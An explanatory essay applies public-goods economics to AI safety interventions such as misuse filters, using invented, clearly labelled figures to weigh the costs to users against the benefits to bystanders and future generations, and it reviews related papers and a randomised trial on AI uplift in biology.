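# Evaluating AI safety interventions as public goods: costs and benefits to users, third parties and future generations

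## Who pays for a safety intervention and who gains from it

A safety intervention is any measure that a company or government takes to reduce harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The company may train its model to refuse certain requests, put a filter in front of it, test it before release or sell it only to customers it has checked, and the government may require some of these measures by law. Nearly all of them burden someone, and often the people who bear the burden are not the people who benefit. For example, a biologist might lose an afternoon because a filter blocks a harmless question, while the same filter prevents an epidemic that would have harmed someone who has never used the model and perhaps was not alive when the company switched the filter on.

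Economists see the same pattern in clean air and flood defences, and they treat much of it as a matter of public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and from which nobody can be excluded. They also have rival tests for whether such a measure is worth having. Some require that everyone gains, others that the total gains exceed the total losses, and others that the threat is grave enough to justify acting without a full count. Anyone applying these tests must first work out who stands to gain or lose, how much, and compared with what.

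### The measures and their bills

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists dozens of safety measures. Some change the model itself. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, or use "unlearning" algorithms to suppress a capability the model already has, such as knowledge of biological weapons. Other measures operate while the model runs. Content filters screen its inputs and outputs, and monitors flag accounts that show signs of malicious use. Developers can also control access by releasing a model in stages or by vetting customers much as banks do. Legal measures range from outright prohibitions to the transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53.

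The choice among these measures also determines who bears the burden. Unlearning takes a capability away from everybody, including honest virologists. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) warn that unlearning may damage useful applications too much to be practical. Vetting preserves access for customers who pass and shuts out the rest. A delay for more testing deprives every would-be user of some months of use, and the developer can lose market share if less careful rivals do not wait. A filter needs extra computing power, which somebody has to pay for.

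Some measures impose no burden on the model's users. Bengio and colleagues mention controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack, and these controls burden laboratories. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to fix vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure quickly, and the infrastructure's owners or taxpayers would pay for that.

### Users, bystanders and people not yet born

Users are the people and firms that choose to use an AI system. Third parties, or bystanders, are living people who are affected by the system but did not choose to use it. Future people are those not yet born when someone decides on a safety intervention. Each group can gain or lose from the intervention.

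The most obvious loss for users is the false refusal, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. The price may also rise if the developer passes on the expense of running the safeguard. In return, safety training protects users from the system's own mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency's chatbot that gives unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about the terms for cancelling a booking. Users also benefit, like everyone else, when an intervention prevents an attack.

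Safety interventions benefit bystanders mainly by preventing attacks. If a hacker uses an AI system to attack a power grid, people lose electricity whether or not they subscribe to the AI system. Interventions can also harm bystanders, though this harm is easier to overlook. When a safeguard slows down a medical researcher, patients who would have had a drug a year sooner have to wait for it, and most of them never used the model.

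The main benefit to future people is avoiding irreversible losses, the most extreme being human extinction (whether people who would then never exist can lose anything is a separate question). Like the patients, future people can lose from delay, because they inherit less if caution slows science or economic growth for a decade. Bengio and colleagues also worry that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and future people could inherit those too.

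This section does not treat the developer as a separate group because, although the developer pays first, the cost then falls on customers through higher prices or on shareholders through lower profits.

### Externalities

An externality is an effect on someone outside a transaction, whose gain or loss the decision-maker does not bear. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024) use the standard example of a factory whose smoke drifts over the people downwind. The factory's owner does not weigh the harm to them when deciding how to manufacture. An AI company and its customers can be in the same position. Both are satisfied with the sale of access to a model, but the risk that somebody else will use the same model to write malware falls largely on people who had no part in the sale. The attacker intends the harm, while the company contributes to it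 as a by-product of selling access.

Externalities can also be good. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) mentions a tool for scientific discovery that may benefit society far more than it earns its developer. Other externalities, which economists call pecuniary, arise only through prices, as when a system displaces workers and pushes down wages. Korinek and Balwit do not want to eliminate every externality. For example, most societies let a firm improve its AI system and take customers from a competitor, even if the competitor loses a lot, so long as consumers benefit and the firm obeys the law.

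*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of how firms deploy AI when it exposes them to cyberattack, puts the gap between private and social loss into a formula. Suppose a breach has probability *p* and costs the firm *L*, so that the firm expects to lose *p* × *L*. Suppose also that outsiders lose *e* dollars for every dollar the firm loses. The total expected damage is then

(1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*.

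A planner who counted everyone's losses would choose how much AI to deploy, and how well to defend it, by treating each loss as (1 + *e*) times what the firm counts. The firm's own prudence is enough if *e* is 0, but if *e* is 2, the firm counts only a third of the damage.

There are good reasons to think that *e* is above zero for AI, though they don't establish how large it is. Bengio and colleagues observe that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They give the example of victims of non-consensual intimate imagery, whose psychological and social harm is not included in the cost of developing the product. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar criticism of AI firms generally, and notes that recent models have reduced the effort, money and skill that a cyberattack requires.

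A company can also spend too little on safety when no third party is at risk. Tsoy models a single AI provider that sells to several competing firms. The provider's safety training protects all of them, but the firms bear the cost of accidents, and the provider recovers its spending only through the access fees it negotiates. A provider that keeps half of the gain will reject any safety measure that returns less than two dollars for each dollar spent. Competition has the opposite effect on the firms, which generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In the model, a legal minimum raises safety, but a strict one cuts profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so these results do not apply directly to a mass-casualty attack.

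The usual remedies either make whoever takes a decision bear its effects on others, through a tax or liability for damage, or constrain the decision in advance through regulation. Liability works only if someone can trace the harm to an actor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses this point for AI agents, which are systems that act on a person's behalf. An agent that orders supplies can change a rival's revenue and, if the supplies matter for safety, the risk to workers, though neither the rival nor the workers authorised it to act. Without a record that connects the agent's decision to its action, no court could divide liability for the damage.

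### Serving the operator or serving everyone

Korinek and Balwit apply the idea of externality to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people want them to. They distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals count. A system has *direct alignment* when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. By "operator" they mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, although they grant that these can be different parties.

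Korinek and Balwit give two versions of an example in which Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. In the first, this dismays Mark. He gave the system too narrow a goal, so direct alignment has failed. In the second, he learns of the polarisation and carries on. The system does what he wants, so the failure is one of social alignment, though the model and the polarisation could be identical in both cases. Better engineering would help Mark in the first case, but in the second he needs a reason to change course, so Korinek and Balwit turn to governance: social norms, taxes, mandates, and impact assessments like those governments already require before building a highway.

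A misuse filter deals mainly with social alignment, because a model that helps someone with a pathogen gives that user what they want but may endanger others. The filter makes the model less helpful to that person to protect everyone else. Because no filter sorts requests perfectly, it also makes the model slightly less helpful to honest users.

People who agree that everyone counts may still disagree on how to combine their interests. A utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight, while a follower of the philosopher John Rawls focuses on the welfare of the worst-off person. Korinek and Balwit concede that no general procedure, short of letting one person dictate, turns individual preferences into a complete and consistent ranking for society. They instead use a partial ranking, made up of the choices on which people broadly agree, and include basic safety against human extinction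 among these. A filter that imposes a small, certain loss on some people to lower a remote risk for everyone is a harder case.

### The example safeguard

The following case is invented, and so are all of its numbers. They are round so that anyone can redo the sums.

In a hypothetical country of 300 million people, 100 million use an AI model. The developer can add a misuse filter that blocks requests that look like preparation for a mass-casualty attack. The filter costs each user $2.00 a year in blocked work and $0.50 a year in a higher price, or $250 million a year across all users. The cost of real safeguards would have to be measured.

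The filter lowers the annual chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people at random, users and bystanders alike, from 0.1% to 0.05%. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 100 expected deaths a year without the filter and 50 with it, so the filter saves 50 expected lives a year. "Expected" means an average over the possibilities. In almost every year there would be no attack even without the filter, so the filter would save no lives.

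Economists compare these lives with the dollars by using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death among them, so their VSL is $10 million. This figure reflects what each person would pay for a very small change in risk, not a price they put on their own life.

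In the invented country, an attack would kill one person in 3,000. The filter cuts the chance of an attack by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000, which lowers each inhabitant's yearly risk of death by 1 in 6 million. At a VSL of $10 million, that reduction is worth about $1.67 per person. Across 300 million people, the total is $500 million, the same as 50 lives at $10 million each.

| Group | People | Yearly cost per person | Yearly benefit per person | Total cost | Total benefit |
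|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | $2.50 | $1.67 | $250 million | $167 million |
| Bystanders | 200 million | $0 | $1.67 | $0 | $333 million |
| Whole country | 300 million | | | $250 million | $500 million |

Two thirds of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, and the filter would protect a user equally well whether or not they agreed to pay. If users replace the firm in the formula above, *e* is 2.

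A VSL of $10 million is somewhat low for the United States today. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, which it gets by adjusting its 2012 figure of $9.1 million for changes in prices and real incomes. At $14.2 million, the filter's yearly benefit would be $710 million, or about $2.37 a person. The probabilities are much less certain than the VSL. An attack with a yearly chance of 0.1% would happen about once in a thousand years, and nobody could distinguish that rate from one in two thousand using records of past attacks.

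The example is also simplified. It counts deaths but not injuries or panic, assumes that every user loses the same $2.50, and describes an attack that the country survives. Later sections change the last two assumptions by adding a remote risk of human extinction and by letting the cost fall much more heavily on some users than on others.

### Compared with what?

Each figure in the table is the difference between outcomes with the filter and outcomes without it. The outcomes without it are the baseline, which has to be forecast. Regulators often do this badly. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, graded the baselines in US agencies' analyses of their own rules from 0 to 5. The average for 2008 to 2010 was 2.4. Of 72 rules, four had a baseline that was unclear or missing, and another 15 asserted one without evidence.

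Whether a group gains or loses from a safety filter can depend on the baseline. Compared with releasing the same model unfiltered, adding the filter makes users worse off and protects bystanders at no loss to them. Compared with never releasing the model, releasing it with the filter makes users better off if the unfiltered model would be worth more to them than its price plus what they lose to the filter. It leaves bystanders worse off if the model raises the risk of an attack and the filter removes only part of that increase.

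The baseline also depends on what other people do. Suppose a rival gives away an equally capable model with no filter next year. Most attackers switch to it, and the example safeguard now lowers the yearly chance of an attack only from 0.1% to 0.09%. The expected number of lives saved falls from 50 to 10 and the benefit from $500 million to $100 million, while users still lose $250 million. Or suppose a law will require such filters from next year anyway. A developer who adds one today then brings the costs and benefits forward by a year but changes nothing after that.

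Bengio and colleagues report that some AI companies define the risk they will tolerate as marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it can mislead over many releases, because the risk each model adds becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten models in turn each add 0.01 percentage points to a 0.1% yearly chance of an attack, every developer can truthfully report a small addition, even though the chance has doubled to 0.2%.

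For the example safeguard, the baseline is the same model in the same country without the filter, all else equal. This matches the developer's choice, which is whether to add the filter. A bystander might still ask why costs and benefits should be measured from an unfiltered model that someone else chose to release.

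## In what sense AI safety is a public good

The example filter's protection is a public good in the economist's sense because the developer could not withhold it from any one bystander. The term does not mean that a government supplies the protection. It also does not fit everything that people call AI safety, which ranges from the locks on a data centre to a smaller chance of a global epidemic.

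### Four types of good

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep people who don't pay from using it. The two properties give four combinations, which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper by sixteen researchers from institutions in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, illustrate with international examples:

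| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| Non-rival | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good, like a stable climate. If the chance of an engineered epidemic falls, it falls for everyone the epidemic could have reached, and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. Published safety research is also a public good, because many laboratories can use the same technique at once and nobody can stop them from reading about it. Before publication, though, the company that found the technique can keep it as a trade secret and share it only with partners, which makes it a club good.

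A secure data centre is a private good because one company's servers leave less room for another's and the owner can keep others out. But if its security stops thieves from copying a model that could help someone build a weapon, people who never use the data centre are safer. Similarly, a filter on a single product uses computing power that could have served other requests, and the developer decides whose requests pass through it, but the lower chance of an attack benefits the whole country.

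Blomquist and colleagues make the same point about the field as a whole. Computing power, research money and skilled staff are rival and excludable, but the protection they help produce is neither. Vaccination is similar, because each dose can be used by only one person but everyone benefits when the outbreak ends. The fact that the protection is a public good therefore does not mean companies must give away the means of producing it.

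Shared tests are harder to place. These are sets of questions or tasks that several developers run on their models so that outsiders can compare the results. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, class a test that serves as a public standard as a public good, since one group's use of it does not prevent another's. Their own model gives a reason for doubt. In it, the power of a single question to tell models apart is

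*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*),

where θ is the difficulty of the question, *c* is the capability of the best current models, and φ is a function that peaks when the two are equal. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. A question with a *z* of 0.8 keeps only a fifth of its power. If one developer trains on the questions, then, the test tells everybody else less, which makes the questions look more like a fish stock than like a stable climate. Esposito and Zhang would keep the live questions secret and publish the procedures. In the terms of the table, they would turn the questions into a club good so that the published results remain informative.

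### How much protection to provide

Someone buying a private good can stop when the next unit is worth no more to her than its price. With a public good everyone receives the same quantity, so the value of one more unit is the total of what it is worth to each person. The economist Paul Samuelson derived the resulting condition in 1954, in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*. Society should provide the good up to the point where

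MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC.

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, meaning what one more unit is worth to them, and so on for all *n* people. MC is the marginal cost, meaning what that extra unit costs to produce.

The developer either adds the example safeguard or leaves it out, so it is worth adding if the sum of its benefits exceeds its cost. The total benefit is $500 million a year, twice the cost, but the users who bear that cost value their own protection at only $167 million.

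To apply the condition at the margin, suppose the developer can also choose a lighter or a stricter filter. The figures for these two filters are also invented.

| Step | Yearly chance of an attack | Extra cost | Extra benefit to everyone | Users' share of that benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter to light filter | 0.10% to 0.08% | $50 million | $200 million | $67 million |
| Light filter to example safeguard | 0.08% to 0.05% | $200 million | $300 million | $100 million |
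| Example safeguard to strict filter | 0.05% to 0.03% | $300 million | $200 million | $67 million |

Users who considered only their own benefit would stop at the light filter, because the example safeguard would cost them another $200 million and give them only $100 million of protection. Under Samuelson's condition, the example safeguard is worth adopting, but the strict filter is not, because it costs $300 million more and adds only $200 million of benefit. The theory of public goods therefore predicts some safety but too little, and it sets an upper limit on how much safety is worth having.

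Applying the condition requires knowing what the protection is worth to each person, and people may not report this accurately. They have reason to understate the value if they expect to be charged in proportion to their answer, and to exaggerate it if they expect others to pay. The condition also adds up dollars regardless of who pays them, so it leaves open whether anyone should compensate the users.

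### Free riding

Suppose the developer let each user switch off the example safeguard and refunded the surcharge to those who did. An honest user who switched it off would save $2.50 a year. Even if her account carried an average share of the risk, the value of her own protection would fall by only about two millionths of a cent, because the filters on everyone else's accounts would still be running. She therefore has a reason to free ride, which means enjoying the protection while others pay for it.

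The light filter is a standard example of this problem. It costs each user $0.50 and gives each of them protection worth $0.67, so all users are better off if everyone keeps it, but each would do even better by switching it off while the others keep it. An agreement among the users would solve this. It would not preserve the full example safeguard, because dropping that safeguard would save each user $2.50 and lose them only $1.67 of protection. The full safeguard will be kept only if somebody also takes the bystanders' interests into account.

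A misuse filter that people could switch off would be useless, since attackers would switch it off. In practice, developers and governments decide whether to adopt such safeguards, and they can free ride on one another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, gives the example of a company that gains when its competitors improve their security but would rather not pay to improve its own. Blomquist and colleagues describe a similar problem among states, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A government may hesitate to invest in safety if it fears that a rival will spend the same resources on offensive AI, even though both would prefer that both invest in safety.

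*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that AI development meets five conditions that together make such a dilemma very hard to escape. One is that each actor does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. The argument depends mostly on this condition, which doesn't hold for every actor. Blomquist and colleagues recall the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members gain so much from a public good that they have reason to provide it even if nobody else contributes. The invented country is in that position. Its inhabitants gain twice what the filter costs, so its government has reason to require the filter even if foreigners benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues also caution that powerful states acting separately may still provoke one another into a race.

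### Whether one developer's measure is worth taking alone

The value of acting alone depends on how different actors' contributions combine, and Blomquist and colleagues discuss three possibilities. To compare them, we can divide the invented market among ten equal developers, each of which can filter its own model for $25 million a year.

In the simplest case, protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. This would be true of the filters if attackers used whichever model they already had. Each filter would then lower the yearly chance of an attack by 0.005 percentage points, which is worth $50 million to the country, whatever the other nine developers did, so a filter would be worth its cost to society even if only one developer used one. For AI, Blomquist and colleagues give the example of work on common standards for safety assessment, which they compare to regulating the gases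 that damaged the ozone layer. They warn that developers may move to places with lighter rules, which would partly undo one country's effort.

Other kinds of protection are only as good as the weakest link. If attackers search for the one model that has no filter, the first nine filters cost $225 million and have no benefit until the tenth is added, for $25 million, and produces the full $500 million benefit. A developer that cares about the public then has an excellent reason to add a filter if it is sure that the others will, and hardly any reason otherwise. A legal minimum or some way of checking on competitors could provide that assurance. Blomquist and colleagues put basic monitoring of AI development in this category because unsafe development in any one country could endanger the rest, as an unnoticed outbreak of disease can. The rival in the previous section that gave away an unfiltered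 model was close to being a weakest link, and the filter kept some of its benefit only because some attackers did not switch to the rival's model.

Sometimes the best single attempt, or "best shot", is enough. One example is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. If one laboratory found a way to do this for advanced AI systems, the others could copy it, and their own less successful attempts would add little. A laboratory acting alone can therefore achieve a great deal, but each may wait for another to fund the attempt.

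AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied the economist Scott Barrett's longer version of this scheme to a future in which governments lead the development of AI far beyond human ability. It classed solving the technical problem of controlling such a system as a best-shot good, like defence against asteroids, and expected a substantial attempt as long as countries were not racing. It put refraining from trying to capture the benefits of AI, or from racing for them, in a separate category, "mutual restraint", in which the good consists of countries not doing something. A developer that delays a release on its own faces the difficulty of mutual restraint, because the delay achieves little if a competitor releases a similar system.

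A safety technique can also change category between discovery and use, because one laboratory can discover it for everyone but each developer has to adopt it separately. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that adoption is now the bottleneck. It cites the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who has "a list of 40 things, none of which seem that hard" that would help but that companies don't want to do. It adds that even Anthropic scored only 35% in the 2024 ratings of risk management by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. A low score does not show which missing measures would have been worth their cost. Still, if the post is right, requiring developers to use known techniques could achieve more than another research grant.

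### Research and tests in short supply

Bengio and colleagues count market failure among four groups of obstacles to managing the risks of AI. Besides the harms to third parties described in the previous section, they cite competition between countries, which may hold back on safety measures if they think others are not adopting comparable ones, and firms that relocate to avoid strict rules. These are mostly arguments about incentives, not measurements of a shortfall. Companies do take some voluntary action, and twelve published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025. However, Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and they report limited evidence that the common measures work over the long term. Measuring how far spending falls short of Samuelson's level would require estimates of the marginal benefits,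 which do not yet exist.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that AI companies do too little safety research because it has large upfront fixed costs and much of the benefit goes to others. Competition for market share also unbalances their research budgets. An AI accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation, so one company's precautions also benefit its competitors.

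Trout proposes an insurance mandate that would lead the main developers to form a specialised insurer for catastrophic losses, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Because this insurer would have to pay for an accident at any of these companies, it would have a reason to fund research that made all of them safer. But it would count only the losses it had to pay for, which would exclude much of bystanders' losses in a very large disaster and nearly all of later generations' losses. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although that company did not fund the research behind the proposal.

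For tests, Esposito and Zhang derive the shortfall formally. Let *I* be the investment in a test, *B* its validity (roughly, how much its scores reveal about a model's real quality), *V*(*B*) the value of that validity to society, and *C*(*I*) the cost. A planner acting for society would invest until the last dollar brought in just one dollar of social value:

*V*′(*B*) × ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*).

A private producer captures only a share α of the value, so it stops when

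α × *V*′(*B*) × ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*).

A producer that receives a smaller share α of the social benefit invests less, as the AI provider does in Tsoy's model. If α is 0.25, the producer stops investing when another dollar would still be worth four dollars to society.

The result follows from the assumption that α is below 1, which is plausible, but Esposito and Zhang do not measure α. Their data, from a company called micro1 that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, instead bear on the claim that good questions become more expensive to write as models improve. The premium that professionals earned over their usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. Esposito and Zhang add that developers have a reason to influence tests in favour of their own models. There may therefore be plenty of tests but a shortage of independent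 ones.

*Position* (2025), a paper on access for outside researchers, proposes a legal requirement that each leading developer release a small "analog" of its main model for anyone to study. The paper relies on the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that private inventors invest too little because others can copy their ideas. It puts the cost at one extra run of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The benefit is less certain because it depends on whether discoveries about the small model also hold for the large one.

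*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), an assessment that draws on interviews and a survey, finds that the openness that widens access to AI also creates more opportunities for misuse. Nobody can be excluded from an open model, so it is available to attackers as well as to honest researchers.

### Safety work that also advances capabilities

The same problem can arise with published safety research. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "safety-capability paradox" for the fact that safety measures often require advanced technical abilities, so it is hard to improve one without the other. For example, better methods for interpreting what happens inside a model could help people supervise it, but could also help them build more powerful and riskier applications.

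Suppose that publishing a technique lowers the yearly chance of an attack in the invented country by 0.02 percentage points by making filters more accurate, but raises it by 0.03 points because developers without filters use the technique to build more capable models. On net, publication causes ten more expected deaths a year, a loss of $100 million. The technique is still non-rival and non-excludable, but the sum of its marginal benefits is negative, so by Samuelson's condition, it should not be published.

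This objection is stronger for some kinds of safety research than for others, which is a reason not to treat them all alike. Blomquist and colleagues think that some measures can advance without much effect on capabilities, including tools that detect harmful content, procedures for responding to incidents, and shutdown mechanisms. They consider other work, such as technical alignment research and improvements in reliability, closely tied to capabilities. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for this second kind of work, because more reliable models sell better. The shortage is likely to be worse for work that improves only safety, so that work is a better use of public money, and it is also safer to publish. Funders would have to look past a project's name, though. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which people use the language of safety to describe advances in capabilities.

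### Four accounts of the good

Several groups of experts have called AI safety, or something close to it, a global public good, but they don't all mean the same thing. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China and the West. Their Oxford statement (IDAIS, 2023) used the phrase and called for public and private investment in safety. They used the phrase again in Venice in September 2024, in their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, 2024).

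Blomquist and colleagues read the Venice statement as treating safety protocols and verification methods as the public good. The passage Gardels quotes from it in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* gives a different reason for using the term, which is that the risks are global. This reason supports calling lower risk a public good, but not the protocols. One of the statement's proposals relies on exclusion, since states could make access to their markets conditional on compliance with global standards. That is a sensible way to discourage free riding on a public good, because it ties the good to something governments can withhold. The scientists also want independent funds for research on safety and verification to grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. They do not derive this share from an estimate of the benefits, as Samuelson's condition would require.

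Later that month, according to Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, 21 researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The declaration stresses the need for a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks, so Blomquist and colleagues identify scientific knowledge as its public good. Such knowledge fits the economic definition well, at least when scientists publish it.

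The United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI took the broadest view in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). According to Blomquist and colleagues, the report's public goods include scientific knowledge, technical standards, institutional capacity and the infrastructure for developing AI. Its recommendations include an international scientific panel and a global fund to narrow the divide between countries. There may be good reasons to share computing infrastructure more widely, but a processor busy with one laboratory's work cannot run another's. Calling this infrastructure a public good is therefore a view about who should have access, not a description of an economic property. A fourth document, a Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024, emphasises the ability to govern AI, which countries can improve by learning from one another's policies.

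Blomquist and colleagues do not choose among these accounts. They suggest several layers, starting with the technical safety of AI systems and adding knowledge and institutions, though they allow that knowledge may be a tool for producing safety rather than a separate good. Treating it as a tool helps keep the focus on safety, which matters because a government could fund a great deal of research and many international meetings without lowering the risk to anyone.

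### Who is responsible, and who can afford it

Describing AI safety as a public good may weaken the accountability of the companies and states that lead AI development. Blomquist and colleagues note that if safety is everybody's concern, the few actors with the most power to provide it may face less pressure to act. But the definition of a public good concerns who benefits and leaves open who should act or pay. Clean air is a public good, and a court can still hold a factory's owner responsible for polluting it. Likewise, 300 million people benefit from the example safeguard, but only the developer can add it. A bystander who rejects the unfiltered model as the baseline could also object to calling the filter the developer's contribution to a common cause.

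Blomquist and colleagues would match the remedy to the scale of the problem, and see no point in negotiating an international agreement for something that a single company can do. They observe that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food began largely at the local or national level and became international later. Starting locally keeps responsibilities clear, but it works less well for a weakest-link problem, where the last country to act determines how safe the others are.

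Poorer countries object that they may have to meet safety requirements that slow their use of AI, although they did little to create the risk. Bengio and colleagues cite a count in which 64.5% of the notable AI models developed in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Blomquist and colleagues compare the dispute to the climate negotiations, in which developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. Those negotiations produced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Blomquist and colleagues doubt that promises of safe AI eventually making every economy richer can satisfy a country that has no say in the rules and may miss the benefits in the meantime. Free access to safety research does not solve the problem either, because a country needs experts and computers to use it.

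Where safety depends on the weakest link, richer countries have a selfish reason to help others pay for it. If nine of the ten developers in the example have filters and the tenth cannot afford one, the country gains $500 million by paying the missing $25 million. But each developer would then prefer to have the country pay for its filter.

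## Estimating what a safeguard costs users and what it spares others

In the example so far, the safeguard saves 50 lives a year and costs its users $250 million. A developer with a real filter would have to estimate both figures. It could estimate much of the cost from its own logs, but the number of lives saved depends on several quantities that nobody observes directly, so it helps to estimate them one at a time.

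### The benefit formula

The expected number of people a safeguard spares each year is

*B* = *P* × *a* × *f* × *N* − *D*.

*P* is the yearly probability of the harm when the AI system runs without the safeguard. The system adds a share *a* of that probability, and the safeguard prevents a fraction *f* of that share. *N* is the number of people harmed if the event happens. *D* is displacement, the harm that still occurs because attackers whom the safeguard stops move to another system.

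| Step in the example | Value | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks without the filter (*P* × *N*) | 0.1% × 100,000 | 100 |
| Attacks that depend on the AI model (*a*) | 80% | 80 |
| Attacks that the filter stops (*f*) | 75% | 60 |
| Attacks that move to another system (*D*) | | 10 |
| Lives saved (*B*) | | 50 |

The values of *a*, *f* and *D* are also invented, and they give the same estimate as before, 50 lives. If a rival gives away an equally capable unfiltered model, as in the earlier case, *D* rises from 10 to 50 and the estimate falls to 10 lives.

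*P* and *N* correspond to the probability and severity of harm, which safety standards usually combine to define risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced systems, and add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse theirs. An estimate of *P* has to start with such a list. Shah and colleagues describe a method called threat modelling, in which analysts work out who might attack, which capabilities the attackers would need from the AI system, and how much damage would follow. This produces plausible routes to a disaster, but somebody then has to judge how probable each one is, mostly without past cases.

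*N* is an average, so a rare extreme case can dominate it. If nine attacks in ten killed 1,000 people each and the tenth killed 991,000, the average would be 100,000, though no attack would kill close to that many. Nearly all of the estimated benefit would then come from the worst case, which analysts know least about. Errors in *P* and *N* also multiply, so if each is three times too high, their product is nine times too high.

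### Marginal risk

The share *a* expresses marginal risk as a fraction. If the AI system multiplies the chance of an attack by *R*, then

*a* = 1 − 1/*R*.

In the example, the yearly chance is 0.1% with the unfiltered model and would be 0.02% without the model, so *R* is 5 and *a* is 80%. When *R* is 1, *a* is zero, so even a perfect filter protects nobody.

One way to estimate *R* is to check whether existing tools can already do what the safeguard blocks. On June 12, 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a gap in the safeguards of Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and the related but less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, and general access to Fable 5 returned only on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable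 models, including competitors', could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the report. If so, *R* was close to 1 for the reported behaviour, and users lost nearly three weeks of access for very little added protection. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the comparison covers only the tasks in the report. It was still the right comparison to make, and Anthropic now proposes to grade such gaps partly by how much they let a user do that existing tools don't.

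Comparing models' outputs is less informative in biology, where an attacker also has to do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models help with that work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of the time. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which automatically block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, with no human guidance, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

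Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

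Other results from the trial suggest there may be a modest effect. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold effect on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, but they devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

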